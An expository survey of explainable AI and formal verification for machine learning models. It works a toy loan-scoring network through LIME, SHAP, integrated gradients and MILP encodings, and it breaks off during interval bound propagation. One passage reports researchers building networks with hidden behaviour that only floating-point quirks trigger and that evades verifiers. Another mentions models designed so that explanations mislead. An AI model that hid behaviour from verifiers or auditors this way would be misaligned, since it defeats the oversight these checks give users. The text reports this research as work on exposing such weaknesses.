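# Explainable AI and formal verification as grounds for trusting machine learning models and large language models

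## What an explanation and a proof each claim

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave an output. Formal verification, an older part of computer science, uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Intel, Amazon and other companies already apply it to conventional hardware and software, as Wing (2020) recounts in *Trustworthy AI*. Researchers have since applied both approaches to machine learning models, largely because nobody writes such a model line by line, and people who cannot read a program need some other reason to trust it. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit a body of data. In Wing's rough description, the resulting neural network is a tangle of if-then-else statements that a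 human would be unlikely to write.

Explanations and proofs give different grounds for trusting a model. In the doctoral dissertation *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xue (2025) argues that engineers need both, along with a clear definition of correct behaviour. Without that definition, there is nothing to prove. A model proved safe is still a black box to the doctor or lawyer who uses it, and an explanation can be as brittle as the model it describes.

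### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that later work on AI cites heavily, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or approving the loan that a model recommends. Trust and reliance often differ. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adds that people may say they trust an AI system but act as though they do not, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

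Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", an explicit behaviour that the user expects. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. For example, a credit-scoring model could keep a contract to predict defaults well but break one to treat two groups of applicants equally. Trust also requires risk, such as the risk of default that a loan officer takes when following a credit score.

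Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to change the model and see whether the user's trust changes. If someone secretly makes the predictions worse and the user's confidence doesn't fall, it came from something else, perhaps a polished interface. A user can therefore have unwarranted trust in an excellent model and avoid being let down only by luck.

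Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both failures predate machine learning, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right 95 percent of the time will do well on average but is still over-relying on it, because they also accept all of its mistakes.

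A proof is evidence about whether a system is trustworthy, but it changes people's attitudes only if they hear of it and understand it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands. An explanation affects the person, and can raise or lower their reliance on a model without changing the model. For this reason, Jacovi and colleagues count greater distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explainable AI. A later section covers user studies of whether explanations have these effects in practice.

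### The models

A supervised model is a function f trained on examples with known answers, such as past loan applicants and whether they repaid. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, while a regressor returns a number.

A neural network computes its function in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

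A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far and generates text by repeating that prediction. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its central operation, self-attention, recomputes the numbers that represent each token as a weighted mix of values from the tokens in the sequence. A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Some write text about an image, and others score how well an image and a caption match.

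Later sections return several times to one network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which stand for two facts about a loan applicant, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

and the lender accepts the applicant when y is at least 0.75. For the applicant (0.5, 0.5) the first term is ReLU(1) = 1 and the second is ReLU(0) = 0, so the score is 1.0 and the lender accepts.

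### The form of an explanation

A person can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom without a separate explanation, and researchers often reserve the word "interpretable" for models like this. For larger models, they use post hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after training. Most of these are local, meaning they explain a single output. For example, a feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, so for the applicant above it would divide the score of 1.0 between x1 and x2. Other explanations cover the whole model. For language models, the main effort of this kind is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

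An explanation can be valuable even when the model is poor. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier with two possible answers and 50 percent accuracy, which is no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about another, a user can tell when to rely on the model, even though its accuracy has not changed.

That benefit depends on the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. A highlighted image or a fluent paragraph can be convincing even when it is wrong about the model. The problem is acute for the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, because it remains unclear whether the answer follows from that reasoning, as Atakishiyev and colleagues point out.

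A local explanation also doesn't cover other inputs, however close. In an example from Xue, LIME, a widely used explanation method, picked out a set of image features that was enough to preserve an image classifier's prediction, but revealing just three more features of the same image changed the prediction. A user who took the first set to be the reason for the label would not have expected seeing more of the image to change it. Ruling out such changes requires a statement about many inputs at once.

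### The form of a verification claim

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the general claim as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

where X is a set of inputs and ψ is a property that the output should have. Together X and ψ make up the specification, the precise statement of what someone wants proved. A counterexample is a specific x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. For the loan network one might take X to be every applicant whose two inputs both lie within 0.1 of 0.5, and ψ to be "y is at least 0.75". X then contains infinitely many applicants, and the claim covers all of them.

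Local robustness, the property researchers study most, requires a classifier to give every input within a distance ε of some example x0 the same label as x0. Specifications can also come from the physics of a task. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network takes five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Ten properties specify which advisories are acceptable in which situations.

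The choice of X and ψ is a human judgement, which the proof depends on but cannot justify. Wing gives the example of a system that recognises cars, which on the road should recognise a dented car just as it would an undamaged one, but on a factory's quality-control line should distinguish the two. A property can be verified only if it can be stated formally, which is difficult for some requirements. Fairness has several reasonable definitions, some of them incompatible, and Wing doubts that every desirable property, such as ethical use of data, can be defined formally.

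A verifier is a program that tries to settle such claims. It reports that the property holds, gives a counterexample, or answers "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute limits that are guaranteed to enclose the network's true outputs. If those limits are too loose to prove a true property, the verifier answers "unknown".

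The scoring of the field's annual contest reflects how much worse a false proof is than no answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two verifiers disagree about whether a property holds, the organisers require the counterexample from the one that reported a violation. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on that one input, whereas checking that the property holds would mean checking a statement about every input in X.

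### What each method establishes about untested inputs

Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A failed test is a counterexample, which proves that the model can behave incorrectly, but a passed test proves only that the model behaved correctly on that input. Conclusions about other inputs are inferences from experience. A tester who tried every loan applicant on a grid with steps of 0.1 would run 121 tests and still have no guarantee about the applicant at (0.55, 0.52).

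A certificate is a computed guarantee about a model's behaviour and may be statistical or deterministic. The simplest statistical certificate comes from random testing. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applicants at random from the population a lender expects to serve, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model failed on 0.1 percent of that population, the chance of 3,000 straight successes would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or just under 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. The auditor can therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

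This guarantee covers applicants whom nobody tested, but only as a group. It allows nearly a thousand failures among a million applicants and doesn't identify them. It also stops applying if the population of applicants changes. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes both weaknesses: probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events, and they rest on assumptions about the distribution of inputs that may not hold in practice. Other statistical certificates do cover every input in a region, but they are computed using random samples, and their stated confidence accounts for the chance that an unlucky draw produced a false certificate.

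A deterministic proof involves no probability and covers every input in X, however rare, so an adversary who searches X for a failure will not find one. The proof does not cover inputs outside X, and finding it can take a lot of computation. For the most common kinds of network and property, the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verification as difficult in practice for networks with more than a few million neurons. Because of this difficulty, the workshop participants thought probabilistic guarantees were more feasible for complex systems.

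### The trusted base

Even a deterministic proof depends on things it does not establish. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what people think it means. It includes the specification, as the dented car shows, and the verifier, which is software and may contain bugs. One of the competition's benchmarks is designed to catch such bugs. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it from 100 logic puzzles, half solvable and half not, and encoded each as a neural network, so the correct verdict is known before any verifier runs.

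The computer's arithmetic is a subtler part of the base. Most verifiers prove properties of a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in single precision because the computer cannot store the intermediate sum exactly. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary from one run to the next on parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit these details, with hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs correctly.

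Counterexamples have the same problem. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample that violated the specification's constraints by a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this loosened the property being checked, so one verifier could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened version, and both would count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output meets the condition for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the verifier that found it keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a verifier that claimed a proof. Results extremely close to the boundary can still differ between machines.

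## Explaining the predictions of supervised models

### Models that people can read directly

Besides short decision trees, several kinds of supervised model need no post hoc explanation. A linear model computes

f(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wd·xd

and each weight w gives the change in the output when its feature rises by one unit. A generalised additive model is more flexible. It adds up one function per feature, f(x) = g1(x1) + … + gd(xd), and a reader can plot each function as a curve.

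The loan network from the previous section is also small enough to read. For inputs between 0 and 1, its score is x1 + x2 when x1 is at most x2, and 2·x2 when x1 is larger. Raising x1 therefore helps an applicant only until it reaches x2. Few real models reduce to a rule this short, and even a model with a simple form can be hard to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can follow a prediction that depends on hundreds of features, even if every weight is visible.

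Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop using post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, gives a logical reason to doubt such explanations. If a simple explanation matched a model completely, the model would no longer be a black box. A simple explanation of a real black box must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user usually doesn't know where. The explanation may still be right on the point the user cares about.

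A common objection to readable models is that they can be less accurate. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of model on three medical datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, beat both linear models and neural networks on all three. In a simulation where risk varied nonlinearly with age and body mass index, the linear model also put weight on irrelevant features, so a reader could have understood it perfectly and still learned something false about the data. These results count against linear models, but they don't show whether an additive model or a well-chosen small tree would have matched the accuracy of the boosted trees.

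### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a small linear model that imitates the original near one input. It needs only to run the original model, not to look inside it. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a set of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing components at random.
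3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses.
5. Select at most K components and fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, minimising the weighted sum of squared errors.

For the loan applicant (0.5, 0.5), suppose that removing a feature means setting it to 0. The network's score is 1.0 with both features present, 0.5 with x2 alone, and 0 with x1 alone or neither. If each removal halves a copy's weight, the best fit to these four cases is

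g = −0.22 + 0.33·z1 + 0.83·z2

where z1 and z2 are 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one. The explanation gives x2 more than twice the weight of x1. It also puts the applicant's own score at 0.94 instead of 1.0, because nothing forces the line through that point. A user who gave all four copies equal weight would get coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75.

LIME can expose a bad model that scores well in tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the held-out test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that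 would not carry over to other messages.

LIME's choice of components and its use of a linear model both limit what it can explain. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of image patches explains the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will approximate it well there.

### Shapley values and SHAP

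Lloyd Shapley proposed the values that bear his name in 1953, as a way for the players in a cooperative game to divide what they earn together. Applied to a prediction, the players are the features. The method adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For d features the formula is

φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

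where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include feature i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so something has to fill the gap. The simplest choice is a baseline, a reference input that supplies the values of the absent features.

The table gives v for the applicant (0.5, 0.5) under two baselines.

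| Features taken from the applicant | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 0 |
| x1 only | f(0.5, 0) = 0 | f(0.5, 0) = 0 |
| x2 only | f(0, 0.5) = 0.5 | f(1, 0.5) = 1.0 |
| Both | f(0.5, 0.5) = 1.0 | f(0.5, 0.5) = 1.0 |

With baseline (0, 0), adding x1 first changes the score by 0, and adding it after x2 changes the score by 0.5, so x1 gets the average, 0.25. Adding x2 first changes the score by 0.5, and adding it after x1 changes the score by 1.0, so x2 gets 0.75. With baseline (1, 0), adding x1 changes nothing in either order, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1.

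Both answers are calculated correctly for the same network and applicant, but they make different comparisons. The first compares the applicant with someone for whom both features are 0. Raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 then helps once x2 is set to the applicant's value. The second compares the applicant with someone who has the maximum x1, which is 1. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the score, because x1 never falls below x2 and has no effect while it is above x2.

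*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that handles missing features by averaging over data. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes one common way to do this, which is to compute Shapley values against each row of a background dataset and average the results. If the background applicants are spread evenly over all values of x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, their average score is about 0.833. The applicant's score exceeds that by 0.167, and each feature gets half of the difference, about 0.083. For the same network, SHAP therefore gives equal credit to two features that earlier got 0 and 1.

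Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all of the following properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and the average output add up to the prediction.
- *Missingness*: an absent feature gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

The proof takes the value function as given. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) explains that each choice of background distribution produces a different set of Shapley values.

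Another choice is how to draw the absent features. Drawing them independently of the present ones can create impossible inputs, such as a three-year-old with a mortgage. Drawing them from people who resemble the applicant avoids this, but can give credit to a feature the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two approaches are certain to agree only when the features are independent. A later section applies Shapley values to Gaussian processes.

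Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the features. One of the medical datasets that Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used has 79 features and therefore about 6 × 10^23 subsets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation from the 2017 paper, samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does. But it uses weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when every subset is included, and it forces the linear model to match the prediction exactly.

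Tree SHAP is a fast, exact method for decision trees. To find v(S) for one tree, it starts at the top and, at each question about a feature in S, follows the branch that the input would take. For any other feature, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training examples that went down each. Instead of repeating this for every subset, the algorithm tracks what share of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf, where a path through the tree ends. Its running time grows as T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. The brute-force method takes time proportional to T·L·M·2^M for M features.

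Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) present a faster method in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. They suppose that each of the other features is present with probability p, compute the average contribution of the feature of interest, and integrate over p from 0 to 1. In the loan network with baseline (0, 0), x1 contributes 0.5 if x2 is present and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.5p and the integral is 0.25, as before. Eight values of p were enough to compute such integrals to the limit of the computer's precision. The method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on ordinary processors, and it is now part of XGBoost, a popular software library for tree models.

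"Exact" here means exact for the value function that Tree SHAP uses. Because the averages follow the branches of a particular tree, two trees that compute the same function can receive different explanations, as Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a model is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. It describes very small changes to the input and can miss larger ones. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

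IGj = (xj − x′j) · ∫ ∂f/∂xj (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). The method suits neural networks because software computes their gradients efficiently and a few dozen points along the line often approximate the integral well.

For the loan applicant and baseline (1, 0), x1 is larger than x2 all along the line, so the slope is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. The attributions are −0.5 × 0 = 0 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as the Shapley values. With baseline (0, 0), x1 equals x2 all along the line, where the network has a corner and no definite slope. Most software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which gives each feature an attribution of 0.5. The Shapley values were 0.25 and 0.75. Integrated gradients raises both features together, while the Shapley calculation also uses the outputs at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which are not on the line.

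### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Following Wachter and colleagues (2017), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define it as the smallest change v that alters the label c:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x0 + v) ≠ c(x0).

An applicant at (0.6, 0.3) has a score of 0.6, and the lender turns them down. Raising x1 would not help, because it already exceeds x2. The nearest accepted applicant is at (0.6, 0.375), so the explanation is "you would have been accepted if x2 had been 0.075 higher". This is more practical than a list of attributions and doesn't require choosing a baseline. But it describes only how the model responds to different numbers, not whether the applicant can change x2 or what else would change along with it.

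Günther and colleagues call any input with a different label a weak counterfactual, and call it strong if no closer input has a different label. A strong counterfactual for this applicant also shows that the lender would reject everyone less than 0.075 away. The search programs used in practice look for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, so they produce weak counterfactuals.

### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

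Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large model, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. A deletion test removes features in order of attributed importance, starting with the highest, and records how quickly the output falls. A steep early fall suggests that the attributions are faithful. For the loan applicant, setting x2 to 0 lowers the score from 1.0 to 0, while setting x1 to 0 lowers it only to 0.5, which supports the explanations that rank x2 first.

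The deletion test also depends on the choice of baseline. If deletion replaced x1 with 1 instead of 0, the model's score would stay at 1.0 and x1 would seem irrelevant. An attribution method can therefore do well on the test partly because it uses the same replacement values. With images, the model's output may also fall because a picture full of grey squares is unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model on the altered data, but then they are testing a different model.

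In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check, replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers and recomputing the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it depends little on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey list failing such checks among the known faults of attribution methods. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can respond to the weights and still misrepresent them.

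These tests have not produced an agreed ranking. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, and their exact method for tree models performed best overall. But Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. A developer can also design a model so that these methods give misleading explanations of it.

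### How far explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how replacing exact ages with age bands affects SHAP and LIME explanations. Changes in the attribution to age correlated with changes in the model's output at 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP, but only about 0.10 for LIME. This is probably because SHAP attributions must add up to the output, while LIME's fitted line can absorb a shift through its constant term. But LIME's results also varied 2.5 to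 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated sampling, and the experiment could not separate the effect of this noise from that of the difference in definition.

SHAP attributions also vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces the variation to randomness in choosing feature subsets, choosing background data, and training the model. More computation reduces the sampling noise, but not the differences between trained models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can receive different SHAP attributions if they come from different model families.

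*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can always be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, and that one training run produces a model that relies more on income while another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both. A tie would avoid this conflict, but a complete ranking does not allow ties. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

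If a lender takes the main reason on a rejection letter from such a ranking, that reason may depend on the random seed used in training. In experiments by Caraker and colleagues, averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models reduced reversals to below 1 percent, although this meant reporting interchangeable features as tied. However, the average describes the group of models, and the lender usually deploys just one.

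### The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

People use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. One study of clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Such predictions can be wrong. In the loan network with baseline (1, 0), x1 gets an attribution of exactly 0, yet lowering x1 from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.7, and the lender rejects the applicant.

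Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this weakness is general among methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete, in a different sense from the one in the ranking result, if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, but not LIME or plain gradients.

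The theorem also requires a class of possible models rich enough to include the behaviours the user wants to tell apart near the input, and flexible enough elsewhere to produce any attribution. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition. The baseline must also put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the model outputs 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between these outputs, which is 1. The output of one such model rises steadily through the input, while the output of another rises to 1.2 at 0.4 and is falling when it passes through 1 at 0.5. Both models receive an attribution of 1, so a user cannot tell from it whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show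 that similar pairs exist for any number of features and for any two local behaviours that the model class allows.

"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning in the theorem. Suppose a user looks at the attribution and declares that the output is rising or falling. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer on the rising model where the user does worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. The theorem states that

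specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always answers "falling" gets 0 and 1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination. This result concerns the worst case and does not imply that users are wrong half the time on ordinary models. It also does not show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although Caraker and colleagues summarise it that way.

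Attributions might be more reliable for trained models than in the theorem's worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They tested how well attributions identified whether the output was sensitive to a feature and whether raising or lowering that feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The networks were small by current standards, but the results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

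Querying the model can work better for a clearly defined question. Running the network on (0.2, 0.5) shows whether the applicant would still be accepted with x1 at 0.2. Trying random values from a range tests whether any change within that range matters. If the model's slope is limited, any significant change in the output covers an interval of some minimum width, so each query has at least some probability p of finding it. After n queries, the chance of detection is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, 22 queries give a 90 percent chance. A feature with no effect never causes a false alarm.

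Such direct tests require many queries when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect, with over 90 percent probability, whether a model responds to a watermark ten pixels in size. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The user must also know in advance what to test, and an attribution can still suggest which features to try.

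### Replies and repairs

Sarpong and Commey respond to evidence that attribution methods disagree by arguing that there is usually no fact about which of two attributions is correct. A method's baseline and other assumptions define what it measures, so methods with different assumptions should give different results. They propose that researchers report these choices with every attribution. This argument defends the mathematics well and helps an analyst who can choose a baseline to suit the question, but it is less useful to a rejected applicant who is given three reasons without a baseline.

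Other researchers blame SHAP's value function and want to replace it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that Shapley values themselves are sound, but that SHAP as it stands should be abandoned wherever rigour is essential. It builds on work by Marques-Silva and Huang, who constructed classifiers for which SHAP ranks features misleadingly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) develops "corrected SHAP scores", which keep Shapley's formula but take the value function from logic-based explanations, the subject of a later section. The correction ties the scores to a provable notion of relevance, but they still reduce the model's behaviour to one number per feature.

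Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Whether it does depends on what the user already knows about the model. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can match the explanation and still give any outputs on a finite set of other inputs. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. Gradients likewise become informative if the user knows that the model's slopes are bounded and cannot change too quickly. If the model is unrestricted, no finite number of explanations helps.

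These results partly support Rudin's case for simple models, but they also suggest that complex models can be kept if each explanation comes with a guarantee about the model's behaviour. The standard is strict, since it counts only what a user can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data and finding bugs. They also identify explanations that are informative however complex the model is. One is a strong counterfactual, which rules out a change of label at every closer point. Another is a rule such as "reject whenever x2 is below 0.3", if it holds for every input it covers, which must be proved.

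## Proving properties of trained classifiers and regressors

### What people try to prove

Local robustness specifications usually require the label to stay the same when each input number changes by at most ε, so the set X is a box around the example. For the loan applicant at (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the claim to prove is that every applicant in this square scores at least 0.75.

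A regressor outputs a number rather than a label, so its specifications limit that number. Collins Aerospace gave VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list the properties of these networks to be checked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Some are robustness properties, in which 2 to 16 of the inputs vary by 5 to 40 percent. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when the inputs shift, or to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

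For safety properties, X is often much larger than a small box. One of the ten properties for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

Verification can cover variation in a model's weights as well as its inputs. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that handles small errors in the weights, such as those caused by rounding them to save memory. In a test on 100 images of handwritten digits, with errors in one layer about the size of 8-bit rounding, it proved that 69 of the images would still get the right label. An earlier method proved this for 13. The same tool can prove some forms of fairness, for example that a credit model's answer does not change when only a sensitive attribute changes.

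### Exact encodings

To prove a property, a verifier usually searches for a counterexample and shows that none exists. In the loan network, a counterexample would be an applicant in the square with a score below 0.75. Apart from the ReLUs, the network is linear, and linear constraints are easy to solve. Within the square, x1 + x2 is always positive, so the first ReLU has no effect. The difference d = x1 − x2 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the second ReLU can be on or off. Verification researchers call such a ReLU unstable.

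A mixed-integer solver handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let r stand for ReLU(d), and let a be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ d, r ≤ 0.2a, r ≤ d + 0.2(1 − a)

force r to equal d when a is 1, and 0 when a is 0. Minimising x1 + x2 − r under these constraints gives exactly 0.8, so the lender accepts everyone in the square.

The same encoding can find the exact robustness radius, the largest ε for which the property holds. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) computes it by finding the smallest change that makes a wrong class score as high as the right one. For the loan applicant the radius is 0.125. Lowering both inputs by that much reduces the score to 0.75, and lowering them any further leads to rejection. This calculation also determines whether a closer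 rejected applicant exists, which most counterfactual search programs do not.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treat the problem as a logical formula with arithmetic. They choose a state for each ReLU, check whether any input fits all the chosen states, and backtrack if none does. Marabou works this way. NeuralSAT also records combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur together, so it can skip any later combination that contains one of them.

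### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

The loan network has only two cases to check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these cases never occur, but the problem is still NP-complete.

The proof of hardness turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a neural network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

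ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c))

is 0 if this clause is true and 1 if it is false. An output y1 that starts at 1 and subtracts one such term per clause therefore equals 1 only when every clause is true. Fractional inputs could satisfy the clauses without being true or false, so a second output y2 adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable. This is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method does. The networks in Manino's benchmark of logic puzzles are the same size as this construction, with one hidden unit per clause and two per variable.

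### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Bound propagation avoids examining cases by computing limits on the network's values over the whole of X. The cheapest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each value. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the new limits are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

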